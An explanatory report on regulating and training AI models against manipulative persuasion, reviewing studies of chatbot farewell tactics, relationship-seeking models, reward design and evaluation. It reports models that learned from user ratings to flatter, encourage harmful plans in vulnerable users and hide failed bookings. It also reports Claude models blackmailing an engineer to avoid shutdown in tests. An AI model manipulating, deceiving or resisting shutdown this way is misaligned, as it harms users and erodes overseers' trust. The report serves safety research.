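De Freitas and colleagues tested whether the tactics work by having 1,161 Americans talk to a chatbot for 15 minutes and then say goodbye. The chatbot gave either a friendly farewell or one of five manipulative replies, assigned at random. People could then leave or chat for up to ten more minutes. In a separate experiment, 1,137 people read one of the replies from a fictional app and rated from 0 to 100 how likely they would be to stop using the app.

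| Reply to the user's goodbye | Average extra time | Average extra messages | Wish to stop using the app |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 16 seconds | 0.2 | 46 |
| Hints at something the user will miss | 98 seconds | 3.6 | 43 |
| Pretends to grab the user's arm | 63 seconds | 1.6 | 74 |
| Demands an answer | 55 seconds | 1.5 | 60 |
| Says the user is leaving too soon | 43 seconds | 1.0 | 48 |
| Says it needs the user and begs them to stay | 42 seconds | 0.9 | 70 |

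All five tactics kept people longer than the neutral reply. Begging, the tactic closest to the guilt trip in the subscription case, kept them for an extra 26 seconds on average. People stayed because they were curious or angry, and neither guilt nor enjoyment explained the effect of any tactic. Guilt may only have an effect in a relationship longer than 15 minutes with Jessie. It might also work differently on a customer who thinks real staff will suffer.

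The most effective reply was "Oh, okay. But before you go, I want to say one more thing." It contains no guilt, fear, false promise or deadline, so a ban on the eight cues that Akbulut and colleagues measured would allow it. Banning the wording itself would also be hard, because an assistant might say the same thing before mentioning a failed rent payment. A reviewer would have to check whether the assistant really had something to say. The reply worked equally well after 5 minutes of conversation and after 15, so it doesn't depend on a long relationship.

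The curiosity hook was also the safest tactic for the company. De Freitas and colleagues did not ask about trust directly, but people who read the hook were no more likely than those who read the neutral reply to want to stop using the app, warn others about it or think someone should sue. The begging and the arm-grabbing made all three more likely. The pattern resembles Luguri and Strahilevitz's result for mild designs, except that participants here seem to have noticed the tactic and tolerated it. De Freitas and colleagues describe the hook as escaping notice, but their participants rated it significantly more manipulative than the neutral reply.

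Noticing that an assistant is steering them may not protect people much either. *AI Watchdog* describes an experiment in which people who correctly recognised the steering still often chose the promoted product. So a company can't solve the problem just by telling users that an assistant has a sales goal, though disclosure may be worthwhile for other reasons.

Extra messages are a poor measure of what an app gains or a user loses. De Freitas and colleagues read 250 of the conversations that continued after a manipulative reply and found that about three-quarters of the people had said again that they wanted to leave. Many replied only to be polite, and one offered to come back after eight in the evening. An app's usage figures would count all these replies as engagement.

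### Chatbots that seek a relationship

Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025), from the University of Oxford and the UK AI Security Institute, studied human-AI relationships over a month in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*. They changed how strongly a model sought a relationship with its user by using a *steering vector*, a pattern that researchers add to a model's internal activity to strengthen a trait or subtract to weaken it. This produced five versions of Llama 3.1 70B, ranging from cold and formal to very warm. The warm versions joked, simulated emotion, claimed to have had experiences of their own and gradually "confided" in the user.

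The researchers randomly assigned 2,028 British adults to one of the versions and asked them to talk to it for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. They also randomly assigned the topics, which were either personal and emotional or political.

At first, people rated the relationship-seeking versions 11 points more engaging than the cold ones on a 100-point scale, but by the twentieth conversation the gap had shrunk to 4 points. People never found the relationship-seeking versions more helpful. Yet those who used them reported about 6 points more sadness when conversations ended, and this difference grew over the month. They were also more eager to seek AI companionship in future.

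Kirk and colleagues describe this as wanting something more while liking it less, a pattern that also occurs in addiction. They found it in 23% of participants, based on how their ratings changed, though this classification is not a diagnosis. For every 23 people who talked to a relationship-seeking version instead of a relationship-avoiding one, about one more person showed the pattern. When the conversations were also about emotional topics, it was one more for every 11.

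The effects were strongest for a moderately warm version, because the warmest one put people off. On a scale where 0 is Llama's normal behaviour and 1 is the warmest version, attachment peaked at around 0.5, and the researchers place the typical model released in 2025 at about 0.28. This makes a ban based on method hard to write. A company can forbid a model to make false claims, such as having had a childhood, but it can't sensibly forbid jokes and kindness. A reviewer who only marks whether a reply is warm would also miss the difference between a little warmth and a lot.

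After four weeks, the trial's relationship-seeking versions had no discernible effect on people's emotional health or on their loneliness and social connections. People who discussed emotional topics ended up with very slightly worse emotional health than those who discussed politics, but no worse than a separate group who had only one conversation, so the difference may be a missed benefit rather than damage. These results would give a company whose threshold forbids only serious harm no reason to make its model less relationship-seeking.

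That conclusion is limited by what the trial covered. Ten minutes a day is much less than a heavy user spends, and the researchers monitored participants' welfare throughout. An average over the general population is also weak evidence about someone who is already isolated or unwell. But random assignment makes the trial better evidence than the study of lonely ChatGPT users in Florida's complaint. OpenAI would need this sort of evidence to apply its rule against relationships that undermine a user's ties to other people.

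### Presence, behaviour and loss

The studies differ in which links they measured between a technique and harm.

| Study | How often the technique appears | Change in behaviour | Loss to the user |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathur and colleagues | Yes, on shopping sites | No | No |
| Luguri and Strahilevitz | No, the researchers supplied the designs | Yes, sign-ups | No, because nobody paid |
| Kran and colleagues | Yes, in replies to prompts meant to elicit it | No | No |
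| De Freitas and colleagues | Yes, in replies to goodbyes | Yes, time and messages after the goodbye | Only the extra time |
| Kirk and colleagues | Yes, in a comparison of 100 models | Partly, mostly through reported feelings and intentions | Yes, emotional and social health |

Kirk and colleagues included one measure of behaviour. At the end of the month, participants could spend extra time saying goodbye to the chatbot, and 44% did. On average, the warm and cold versions did not differ significantly on this measure, so the evidence that warmth causes attachment comes mainly from participants' self-reports.

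Manipulation can be frequent and clearly change behaviour while causing only a small measured loss of time. Suppose users of a companion app say goodbye in a fifth of their conversations, 37.4% of the replies to those goodbyes are manipulative, and the tactics appear as often as they did in the six apps and work as well as they did on Jessie's users. In 1,000 conversations, there would be 200 goodbyes and about 75 manipulative replies. Each manipulative reply would keep the user for about 40 extra seconds, which adds up to about 50 minutes, or about three seconds per conversation.

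On these numbers, a method ban would require the app to rewrite more than a third of its farewells, while a harm threshold would allow all of them. But the calculation counts only the minutes after a single goodbye, so it would miss the harm to a teenager who stays up an hour later every night because the companion keeps prolonging the conversation. None of these studies followed anyone in that situation.

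## Training a model to follow each kind of rule

The developer of a companion app can try to stop manipulative farewells by adding a line to the model's instructions, much as Costello and colleagues told GPT-4o to be accurate. But whoever writes the instructions can delete that line. A company that wants its model to follow a rule in every product has to train the model to do so.

The usual method is *reinforcement learning*. The model writes several replies to the same message, and a program scores each one, then adjusts the model to make high-scoring replies more likely and low-scoring ones less likely. The score, called the *reward*, normally has several parts. According to *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), OpenAI considers whether answers are correct, safe and in line with its Model Spec, and whether users like them. The weight of each part affects how the model behaves.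 To train a model on a rule about persuasion, a company has to turn the rule into one of these parts.

### A reward for a method ban

For a method ban, the training could work like this:

1. The company writes a definition of each banned technique, with examples that break the rule and near misses that don't, such as a reminder about a real tax deadline.
2. It generates practice conversations in which the technique would be useful. A language model can play customers who want to cancel, while an invented operator tells the assistant to keep them.
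3. The model in training writes several replies in each conversation.
4. A model judge marks every banned technique it finds.
5. The training program subtracts a penalty for each mark.

The reward for a reply is then

*R* = *Q* − *w* × *c*

where *Q* is the reply's score for everything else the company wants, *c* is the number of banned techniques the judge marks and *w* is the penalty for each one.

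Practice conversations are easier to judge than real ones because the company makes up the operator's price list and can tell the judge whether a deadline is false. The company can also include users who have asked for pressure, so that the model learns the exception as well as the rule.

The judge is the most obvious source of error, because *c* counts only what the judge marks. Suppose a guilt trip scores 7 on quality, because it keeps more customers, and a plain reply scores 6. With a penalty of 3 points, the plain reply earns more on average as long as the judge catches more than a third of the guilt trips. But its misses won't be random. If it always marks "you're letting the team down" and never marks "the team will try to understand", the model will learn to use the second line.

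A judge that wrongly penalises clear warnings can also train the model to give vaguer ones. Suppose a clear warning about chest pain scores 7 and a vaguer one scores 6.5. If the judge wrongly marks a fifth of the clear warnings as fearmongering and deducts 3 points from each, their average reward falls to 7 − 0.2 × 3 = 6.4, and training favours the vague warning. Raising the penalty to stop more guilt trips would reduce the average reward for clear warnings further.

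The other errors come from the company's choices. A technique missing from the definitions never adds to *c*. A model trained only on cancellations may still use guilt when a user wants to log off for the night. And if *Q* includes points for keeping customers, the two parts of the reward conflict.

### A reward for a harm threshold

The earlier formula for a harm threshold can become a reward too:

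*R* = *Q* − *w* × max(0, *p* × *s* − *T*)

As before, *p* is the extra probability of harm, *s* is its severity and *T* is the threshold. The "max" keeps the penalty at zero until the expected harm passes *T*, and then the penalty grows with the excess.

The arithmetic is as simple as for a method ban, but the training program has nothing to count, so it needs estimates of *p* and *s*. These can come from three sources.

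A model judge reads the reply, together with any relevant medical or financial research, and estimates the consequences. In the medicine case, the one-sided reply had a 0.55% chance of causing a stroke, based on the earlier figures. If the company values a stroke at $200,000, the expected harm is $1,100, which is $900 over a threshold of $200. But if the judge assumes that the reply persuades 1% of users to stop taking their tablets, when the true figure is 11%, its estimate falls to $100 and there is no penalty. The text of the reply would not reveal this mistake, because the mistake is about how patients behave.

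**Simulated users.** One language model can play a patient with doubts about their tablets, and a second can estimate whether that patient would stop taking them. Repeating this with the fuller reply gives the baseline. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) describes a similar setup with a different purpose. In one of its settings, a language model rated how likely a simulated user was to act on harmful advice, and a program then used that probability to randomly determine whether the user did.

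Simulated patients may be more gullible or more stubborn than real ones. Williams and colleagues had to switch to a stronger simulator model in that setting because the first one wasn't realistic enough. The model being trained can also learn to exploit the simulator's quirks. If simulated patients always keep taking their tablets when a reply ends with "talk to your doctor", the model could add that sentence to any reply and avoid the penalty.

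**Later outcomes.** A subscription business could record refunds, and a health app could ask users for permission to see whether they renewed a prescription. This would replace guesses about users with facts, but the facts would arrive late and be incomplete. A user might have 40 conversations in the month before they stop taking their tablets, and the company would have to estimate how much each one contributed. It would also need a comparison group.

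If a company trains a model on outcome data, the model has to harm people before the company can penalise it, which is unacceptable when the harm is a stroke. Outcome data is therefore most useful for harms that are common, small and quick to appear, such as unwanted $12 charges, but these fall below a threshold set at serious harm.

The threshold also causes a problem during training, because a reply with an expected harm of $199 gets no penalty, just like a harmless one. If pressing users harder raises *Q*, training will push the model towards the limit. Because the harm estimates are uncertain, some replies that seem to fall just below the limit will really be above it. A company could allow for this by starting the penalty well below the harm it wants to forbid.

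### Training on users' approval

Many companies already collect a simpler outcome, whether the user clicked thumbs up or thumbs down. These ratings are free and immediate, and a company might expect users who have been harmed to click thumbs down. Williams and colleagues tested this expectation with simulated users because the same experiment on real people would have been expensive and ethically doubtful.

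They started with Llama 3 8B, a small model from Meta that already had safety training. Another language model took the part of the user and rated each reply from 1 to 10. The program treated the top sixteenth of conversations as thumbs up and the bottom sixteenth as thumbs down, trained the model on both groups, and repeated the process. There were four settings:

- In *therapy talk*, users described a temptation such as gambling, theft or drugs, and gave high ratings to replies that encouraged it. The model learned to encourage them.
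- In *booking assistance*, the model tried to book a flight or a restaurant table and got an error message that the user couldn't see. It learned to claim that the booking had gone through.
- In *action advice*, users were unsure whether to do something harmful for the first time, and those who did it had a good experience and rated the rest of the conversation more highly. The model learned to leave out the drawbacks.
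- In *political questions*, users hinted at their opinions. The model learned to agree strongly, however extreme the opinion was.

Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds of training. One group of conversations in the action-advice setting was about neglecting medication, so a model has learned something close to the behaviour in the medicine case from ratings alone, without being told to select its facts.

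The researchers then made the therapy setting more realistic by having most users reward good advice. Even when only 2% of users were open to manipulation, the model learned to identify them and encourage their harmful plans, while giving everyone else sensible answers. In the first version, it could use notes that described these users as gullible or dependent on the chatbot. In another, the only clue was that one group liked red and the other liked blue, and the model learned to use that instead. When the opening messages gave no clue, it relied on the rest of the conversation and made more mistakes, behaving harmfully in 75% of conversations with the users open to manipulation and in 20% of those with the others.

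This matters for any reward based on an average. If a model harms all of the 2% and nobody else, 98 of 100 randomly chosen conversations look fine. Standard tests for flattery and toxic language showed no difference between the model trained this way and the original.

Williams and colleagues tried two remedies. The first was to mix existing safety data into the training material, making up as much as 75% of it. In the therapy setting this barely reduced the harmful behaviour, but it improved the model's scores on standard tests, so a company relying on those tests would have overestimated how much safer the model had become.

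The second remedy was to have a model judge remove harmful conversations before training. The researchers tried four versions, including one with a written set of principles and one that used the rejected replies as examples of what to avoid. The judges often helped, but no version worked well in every setting. In the therapy setting, the judges caught most of the plainly harmful replies, but the model still learned harmful behaviour from the borderline replies they missed.

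The booking results are the most relevant to a method ban. With a judge in place, the model stopped lying about bookings and began talking users out of them, for example by asking whether they really wanted to go to New York in this weather. Users never found out about the booking error, so the model still avoided a bad rating. This happened even though the researchers had told the judge that users couldn't see the error and that hiding it was a form of deception.

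These experiments show what training can produce but give little evidence of how often it happens in practice. The booking tool failed every time, and the researchers admit that it is unrealistic for harmful actions to lead to better ratings. The models were also small by current standards, although the same pattern appeared in a Google model with 27 billion parameters. Williams and colleagues argue that their results still matter as long as a few real users reward harmful replies. They also cite a study of real people by Jiaxin Wen and colleagues, who found that models trained on human ratings could learn to mislead the raters about whether an answer was correct.

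### The April 2025 ChatGPT update

OpenAI had a similar problem in ChatGPT, which 500 million people used each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. On 24 and 25 April 2025, it released an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT at the time. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

OpenAI explained a week later that the update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The company believed that this and other changes had weakened its primary reward, which had been holding sycophancy in check. That can happen even if no one removes a safeguard. Suppose an honest reply scores 0.8 on the primary reward and 0.5 on user ratings, while a flattering reply scores 0.6 and 0.9. The honest reply scores higher on the primary reward alone, but if both rewards have equal weight, the flattering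 reply scores higher, by 1.5 to 1.3. The honest reply stays ahead only if user ratings count for less than half as much as the primary reward.

OpenAI's tests before the launch mostly looked good, and the small group of users who tried the new version liked it. Some of the company's expert testers said it felt slightly off, but OpenAI relied on the test results over their impressions and launched it. By Sunday 27 April it was clear the model wasn't behaving as intended. The company changed the model's instructions that night and on Monday began restoring the previous version, a process that took about 24 hours.

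OpenAI's Model Spec already had a written rule discouraging sycophancy as a method, but none of the tests required for a launch checked whether the model followed it. A harm threshold based on user satisfaction wouldn't have helped either, because satisfaction was the measure that had gone wrong. The company later promised to treat problems with deception, personality and the like as reasons to block a launch, even when the metrics look good.

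OpenAI described this explanation as an early assessment. The update also changed how the model used memory and added more recent data, so the episode can't show how much of the flattery came from the ratings. The episode, which involved real users, does fit what Williams and colleagues had found five months earlier with simulated users.

### Substitution

When training rewards a model for persuading people and penalizes listed cues, the model scores highest by using the most persuasive technique that isn't on the list. Training can therefore replace a banned technique with an unlisted one, which is called *substitution*.

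The table below gives an example from the subscription case, using invented figures. The model gets one point for each percentage point of customers who stay and loses 10 points for using a banned technique.

| Reply | Customers who stay | Reward without the ban | Reward with the ban |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain reply | 5% | 5 | 5 |
| Guilt trip | 12% | 12 | 2 |
| Invented deadline | 10% | 10 | 0 |
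| Message about a 30-day streak | 11% | 11 | 11 |

The ban shifts training from favouring the guilt trip to favouring the streak message, and the operator keeps 11% of departing customers instead of 12%. The company would have removed a technique but left its effect almost unchanged. It could add streaks to the list, but training would then favour the next most effective message.

A harm penalty causes a different kind of substitution, in which the model moves to harms that the estimates miss. If the judge considers each conversation separately, the missed harms could be ones that build up over months. If the estimates describe an average user, the missed harms could be ones that affect a small group, like the 2% in the therapy experiment.

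The best direct evidence is the booking experiment, where blocking one dishonest tactic led the model to use a subtler one. However, the judge in that experiment applied a general standard of harm rather than a list of cues. The other evidence is indirect. In the companion-app study, the curiosity hook kept users longer than begging did, so some effective techniques are outside the usual lists. In the study by Sabour and colleagues, a model with a hidden goal did as well without a list of tactics as with one, so models can find techniques for themselves. But none of these researchers trained a model to persuade people while penalising it for a fixed list of cues. The claim that a method ban would cause substitution is therefore an inference, though a fairly strong one given how reinforcement learning works.

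Substitution can also be harmless. If a model replaces guilt trips with true and relevant reasons to stay, the ban has worked. The outcome depends on which other methods are effective. In political conversations, giving many facts worked better than emotional tactics, so a model might move towards facts, though perhaps carefully selected ones.

The surest remedy is to stop rewarding persuasion. Without the points for keeping customers, the streak message in the table scores no higher than the plain reply. OpenAI's commitment not to optimise for revenue or unhelpful time in the app is an example of this approach. A company whose model serves other businesses would also need practice conversations in which the best-scoring reply tries to keep the customer using only honest reasons. This is because companies also reward models for following instructions, and an operator can instruct a model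 to keep customers.

### Teaching the reasons as well as the examples

A longer list of techniques can't cover one that nobody has thought of. To handle a new technique, the model has to learn something more general than its training examples. Several companies have tried this by teaching models the reasons for the rules along with the rules themselves.

OpenAI's *Deliberative alignment* (2024) describes one such method. In older methods, people or models used a written policy to label replies as good or bad, and the model in training saw only the labels. It had to infer the policy from them. In *deliberative alignment*, the model learns the text of the policy and practises reasoning about it:

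1. OpenAI first trains a model to be helpful, without any safety data.
2. It then gives a model the relevant policy along with each request, and collects answers whose written reasoning refers to that policy.
3. A second model, which can also see the policy, filters out poor answers.
4. OpenAI removes the policy text from the requests and trains the model on what remains, so the model has to recall the policy for itself.
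5. Finally, it uses reinforcement learning, with the second model scoring the answers.

OpenAI's o1 model, trained this way, was better than GPT-4o at refusing disguised harmful requests and less likely to refuse harmless ones. The second result gives some hope that a ban on frightening people wouldn't suppress warnings about strokes. But these tests covered requests for dangerous or illegal help, not how the model influences its user.

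This training approach seems to suit a ban on specific persuasion methods better than a harm threshold. A model that has learned the definition of false urgency can check its draft reply against it, but even after learning the text of a harm threshold, the model still needs to estimate how many patients would stop taking their tablets.

OpenAI wrote in 2026 that deliberative alignment helps but is "not a complete solution", because a model can give the right answers in training for the wrong reasons. For example, a model trained on subscription cancellations might learn to be brief whenever someone mentions a subscription, but still make a user feel guilty for ending a chat.

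*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026), an Anthropic study, compared training on examples with training on reasons. It started from fictional tests in which older Claude models sometimes behaved very badly. One test gave the model a chance to blackmail an engineer to avoid being shut down, and others let it sabotage research or frame someone for a crime. The researchers trained versions of Claude Sonnet 4 on different material and measured how often they misbehaved. Amounts of training material are given in tokens, which are words or parts of words.

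| Training material | Amount | Misbehaved in the tests |
|---|---|---|
| None added | – | 22% |
| Examples of a model resisting similar temptations | 30 million tokens | 15% |
| Similar examples in which the model also discusses its values | about 30 million | about 3% |
| More of the same | about 85 million | about 1% |
| Advice to users who face ethical dilemmas of their own | 3 million | about 1% |

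The plain examples did little, even though each showed the model doing the right thing in a situation much like the test. Adding reasons worked far better. The advice to users was much less like the test, because the user had the dilemma and the model only gave advice, but it worked as well as the largest set of examples with about a twenty-eighth of the text. The quality of the reasoning also mattered. Misbehaviour rose to 19% when the researchers skipped the step in which Claude rewrote each answer to fit Anthropic's constitution.

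The researchers also ran a broader set of automated audits. Training on cases like the test didn't improve those results, while training on the advice data produced the best overall score. The same problem appeared in a released model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic had trained on cases like the test. It almost never blackmailed anyone, but it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5 in situations far from its training.

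Training on documents also helped. After Kutasov and colleagues trained a model on texts about the constitution and on stories of AIs behaving well, its blackmail rate fell from 65% to 19%, even though the stories weren't about blackmail.

To apply the advice method to persuasion, developers might train a model on conversations in which a shop owner asks whether to put a fake countdown on their website. The model would explain why that treats customers unfairly and suggest an honest alternative. It might then avoid the streak message too, without having seen one in training. That is a guess, because Kutasov and colleagues didn't test rules about persuasion, and blackmailing an engineer is very different from nudging a customer. They also say they don't fully understand why some of their methods work.

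Some direct training generalises. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, had AI agents devise training methods against ten problems that public tests already measure, including deception and sycophancy. The best methods also improved results on a test the agents hadn't trained for, in audits with longer conversations, and on larger models. Kutasov and colleagues accept that training directly on a problem is sensible when the problem is narrow, but they objected to it for blackmail because they saw blackmail as a symptom of something broader.

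In December 2026, however, Lindsey wrote on behalf of an Anthropic research team that alignment training "often generalizes poorly", and that efforts to shape Claude's character often changed its behaviour only in narrow contexts (*Interpretability team priorities update*, 2026). This is compatible with the May results, which came from trying many kinds of training material and finding a few that generalized. But a company shouldn't assume that training on its own explanation of why manipulation is wrong will generalize.

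Invented deadlines and false promises are narrow problems, so a company can generate thousands of examples, give the judge the true facts and train the model against these tactics directly. Misleading omissions and new tricks are much more varied, so training the model on the reasons behind the rules is more promising for them.

If the reward is faulty, a model that is allowed to weigh the user's good against a little manipulation could learn to find a benefit every time. Williams and colleagues asked their manipulative models to write out their reasoning before replying. The models nearly always justified the harmful advice by claiming that it was good for the user, and they were often willing to deceive people for their supposed benefit. Under a firm ban, a claimed benefit to the user can't justify manipulation.

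Reading a model's reasoning may not reveal the problem either. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing down its reasoning. A company that combines a list with judgement could instead leave one technique, such as the streak message, out of both the list and the practice conversations, then check whether the trained model uses it.

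## Measuring whether a model complies

After training a model on either rule, a company has to check whether the training worked. For a method ban, an evaluator measures the model's *propensity*, or how often its replies contain a banned technique. Most of this can be done from transcripts alone. For a harm threshold, the evaluator has to count how many people end up worse off than they would have been with a better reply. That number depends partly on the model's *efficacy*, or how far its messages change what people believe or do, which transcripts don't show.

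### Counting techniques

The evaluator first has to choose whether to count replies or conversations that contain cues. Akbulut and colleagues gave one model only a covert goal, and it used cues in 8.8% of its replies. Participants had at least five exchanges with it. If every reply had the same 8.8% chance of containing a cue, then 1 − 0.912⁵ = 37% of five-reply conversations would contain at least one. The real share is likely to be lower, because cues probably cluster in certain conversations. Still, a company could report a rate several times lower for the same model by counting replies instead of conversations.

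People can't read millions of replies, so evaluators use a model judge and check a sample of its verdicts against human ones. Kowal, Timm and colleagues (2025), in *It's the Thought that Counts*, tested a judge that decides whether a message is an attempt to persuade. Three researchers labelled a sample of messages, and the judge agreed with the majority on 84% of them. Because some of that agreement is luck, researchers also report *Cohen's kappa*, which is 0 when two raters agree no more than chance would predict and 1 when they always agree. Here it was 0.66, which implies that chance alone would have produced about 53% agreement.

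The human labels have errors too. The three researchers had discussed borderline cases beforehand, yet their agreement on a similar measure was only 0.57. People seem to agree even less about manipulative cues. Akbulut and colleagues asked experts to label a few of their hardest examples. On a scale where 0 again means chance, the experts' agreement was 0.15 with the model judge and −0.046 with ordinary people. Akbulut and colleagues take this as a sign that the judge is closer to the experts than ordinary people are. But 0.15 is so close to chance that the hardest replies may have no settled answer for a judge to match.

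Judges do better with yes-or-no questions. Kowal and colleagues told GPT-4o to persuade at a chosen intensity and asked the judge to identify that intensity. The judge was right 86% of the time with two levels, but only 2% of the time with 100 levels, where it often answered 85. A company should therefore ask the judge, for example, whether a reply invents a deadline, rather than how manipulative the reply is out of 100.

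If a technique is rare, even a good judge can be wrong about most of the replies it flags. Suppose that 1% of 10,000 replies use the technique, and the judge catches 90% of these and wrongly flags 5% of the rest. It would flag 90 replies correctly and 495 wrongly.

| | Contains a cue | No cue | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 90 | 495 | 585 |
| Not flagged | 10 | 9,405 | 9,415 |
| Total | 100 | 9,900 | 10,000 |

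The judge labels 95% of replies correctly, but only 90 of the 585 it flags, or about 15%, contain a cue. A company that reported the flagged share would say that 5.9% of replies contain a cue, when the true figure was 1%.

These error rates are realistic. On clear examples, Akbulut and colleagues' judge found 94% of the cues and, going by its other published scores, wrongly flagged about 5% of the clean replies. It must wrongly flag a smaller share of everyday replies, because it flagged only 1.9% of replies in simulated conversations where the model was just helping someone decide. But even if it wrongly flagged only 1% of clean replies, fewer than half of the flagged replies in the example would contain a cue.

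The same judge's flags are much more reliable in a test designed to elicit cues. If 30% of the replies contain a cue, 2,700 of the 3,050 flags are correct, or 89%. A judge that performed well in such a test may therefore produce mostly false alarms when a company runs it on ordinary conversations.

The simplest remedy is to have people read the flagged replies, which in the example means 585 instead of 10,000, plus a random sample of the others to see what the judge missed. The company can also correct the total with arithmetic. It subtracts the false-alarm rate from the flagged share, then divides by the catch rate minus the false-alarm rate:

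(0.0585 − 0.05) / (0.90 − 0.05) = 0.01

This recovers the true 1%, but it requires very accurate error rates. If the judge really flags 5.5% of clean replies, the same calculation gives 0.4%.

An evaluator also has to count the good replies that a model fails to give. A model that never mentioned danger would get a perfect score on a test that only checks for fearmongering. The test should therefore include users who need a frightening answer, such as the one with chest pain, and mark the model down if it doesn't warn them.

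### Counting harm

The best way to find out how a model affects people is a randomised trial. Researchers randomly assign people to talk to the model or to get the baseline treatment, so that the groups otherwise differ only by chance, and then compare the outcomes.

Researchers often report the result as an *odds ratio*. The odds of an outcome are the number of people who had it divided by the number who didn't. In Akbulut and colleagues' finance studies, 316 people strengthened their view after talking to the model instructed to use cues and 328 didn't, for odds of 0.96. Among those who read flip cards, 99 did and 489 didn't, for odds of 0.20. Dividing the first odds by the second gives an odds ratio of about 4.8, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 3.6 to 6.2.

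Readers can easily mistake an odds ratio of 4.8 for "4.8 times as likely". 49% of the first group strengthened their view, compared with 17% of the second, so the first group was about 2.9 times as likely to do so. A harm threshold should be applied to the increase in probability, which here is 32 percentage points, rather than to either ratio. An odds ratio of 2 could describe a rise from 1 in 10,000 to 2 in 10,000, or from 50% to 67%, which would mean very different amounts of harm. An evaluator applying a threshold should therefore ask for the raw counts.

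How many people a trial needs depends on how common the outcome is. A standard approximation for the number in each group is

*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

where *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the probabilities of the outcome in the two groups. The 1.96 sets the risk of a false alarm at 5%, and the 0.84 gives the trial 80% *power*, meaning an 80% chance of detecting the difference if it exists. In the subscription case, where an invented deadline raises the share of unwanted charges from 10% to 15%, a trial would need about 680 people per group.

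Suppose a reply raises the risk of a serious harm from 1 in 10,000 to 2 in 10,000. The bracket comes to about 0.0003 and the squared difference is 0.00000001, so the trial needs about 235,000 people per group. That is 470,000 in total, about 47 times as many as in all nine DeepMind studies combined.

Such a trial would also hurt people. Around 47 people would come to serious harm in one group and 24 in the other, so the researchers would have caused about 23 strokes or breakdowns. Akbulut and colleagues consider it indefensible to cause real harm in an experiment, citing the Belmont Report of 1979, an American statement of research ethics. Asking for consent doesn't solve the problem. To agree to the risk, people would have to know that a chatbot will try to talk them out of their medicine, and knowing this would put them on their guard and spoil the measurement.

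Researchers can measure choices in which people have little at stake. In the US and UK finance studies, participants believed that a $1 or £1 bonus could double or halve if they staked it. This shows whether a conversation changes what people do with a dollar, but they may be more careful with their savings. For health, researchers could ask people whether they would stop taking the tablets in an imaginary patient's place, and use medical research to estimate the risk of a stroke. This would require far fewer participants than counting actual strokes, since many more people would say they'd stop the tablets than would ever have a stroke. However, what people say they would do is only a rough guide to what they do.

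Researchers can also test a model on simulated users played by a language model, which can't be physically harmed. Akbulut and colleagues let the model they were testing behave more aggressively towards simulated participants than they would have allowed with real ones. But when given only a covert goal, it used cues about two and a half times as often with simulated participants as with people. A company that relied on this simulation would have overestimated how often the model used cues with people, and a different simulator might lead to an underestimate.

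**Monitoring after release.** OpenAI estimates in its GPT-5.5 system card how often the model produces disallowed content, using a sample that resembles real, de-identified user traffic. OpenAI says in its August 2026 updates for GPT-5.6 that it keeps monitoring its content categories after launch. These figures describe what a model writes, so they are better suited to checking compliance with a method ban than with a harm threshold.

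A company could get closer to a trial by releasing improvements in stages. For example, it could give a possible fix for one-sided medical answers to a random half of users first and compare the two halves. Nobody would get a worse assistant than the one they already had, and a popular product could easily reach 235,000 users per group. A staged release is easiest to defend while the company is still unsure whether the fix works. The company would also need users' permission to track their health.

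The company must decide in advance what to do when a result is unclear. Google reported that Gemini 3 Pro was more prone to manipulate than earlier models, but that it saw no evidence that the model was more effective at it. Kowal, Timm and colleagues (2026) point out in *Revisiting Frontier LLMs’ Attempts to Persuade on Extreme Topics* that the odds of switching sides had more than doubled on average compared with Gemini 2.5 Pro. They think the newer model is probably more persuasive, but the study had too few data points to establish the difference, and its wide margins of error are also compatible with no change.

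If a company restricts a model only after someone has demonstrated harm, a small study makes release more likely, because it seldom has enough data to demonstrate harm. The company could instead require the top of the confidence interval for harm to fall below the threshold. A small study would then make release less likely, because its interval is wide, and the company would have a reason to pay for a larger one.

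### Tests against a written spec

Evaluators can also test a model against its maker's own published rules, clause by clause. In *SpecEval*, Ahmed, Klyman and colleagues (2025) audited 16 models from six developers against rules from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. GPT-4.1 wrote the test prompts, and the researchers kept 20 for each statement in the rules, or 2,360 in all. In the main comparison, each company's own model judged the replies. The researchers reasoned that a model should at least satisfy its maker's rules when judged by its maker's own model.

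GPT-4.1 complied 79% of the time on average, but less often with the clause on political manipulation. Newer models have since replaced all of those tested, so the scores don't cover current models. With only 20 prompts per clause, a score of 79% on a single clause has a margin of error of about 18 percentage points. Ahmed and colleagues chose the prompts to draw out both good and bad replies, so the scores don't measure how often a model breaks a rule in ordinary use.

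Ahmed and colleagues also found a problem that better models won't necessarily solve. OpenAI's clause on imminent harm told the model to offer generic advice with a disclaimer. When models explained how to perform CPR, the judges marked them as breaking the clause, even though CPR might have saved the person's life. Ahmed and colleagues blame the clause's wording. Someone should therefore read the failed replies before the company trains the model to avoid them.

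OpenAI's test suite, which Guo and Wolfe introduced in March 2026, has 596 prompts covering 225 clauses of the Model Spec. Each prompt comes with a *rubric*, a short note on what compliance means in that conversation. GPT-5 Thinking reads the Model Spec, the conversation and the rubric, and scores the tested model's reply from 1 to 7. It does this five times, and the reply passes if the median score is 6 or 7.

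Rubrics make omissions much easier to grade. For the medicine case, the rubric could require the reply to mention the risk of a stroke. The judge then doesn't have to decide which facts matter, because a person with medical knowledge has already done so. Rubrics work only for conversations prepared in advance, since nobody can write one for every real conversation.

GPT-4o passed 72% of the prompts, GPT-5 Thinking 89% and GPT-5.4 Thinking 87%. Guo and Wolfe advise against taking the absolute scores too seriously, since they don't weight the prompts by importance or by how often such situations arise. They report results for whole sections of the document and give no score for manipulation. Such a score would be of little use anyway, because there are fewer than three prompts per clause on average. A model that broke a rule a fifth of the time would still pass three prompts in a row about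 half the time.

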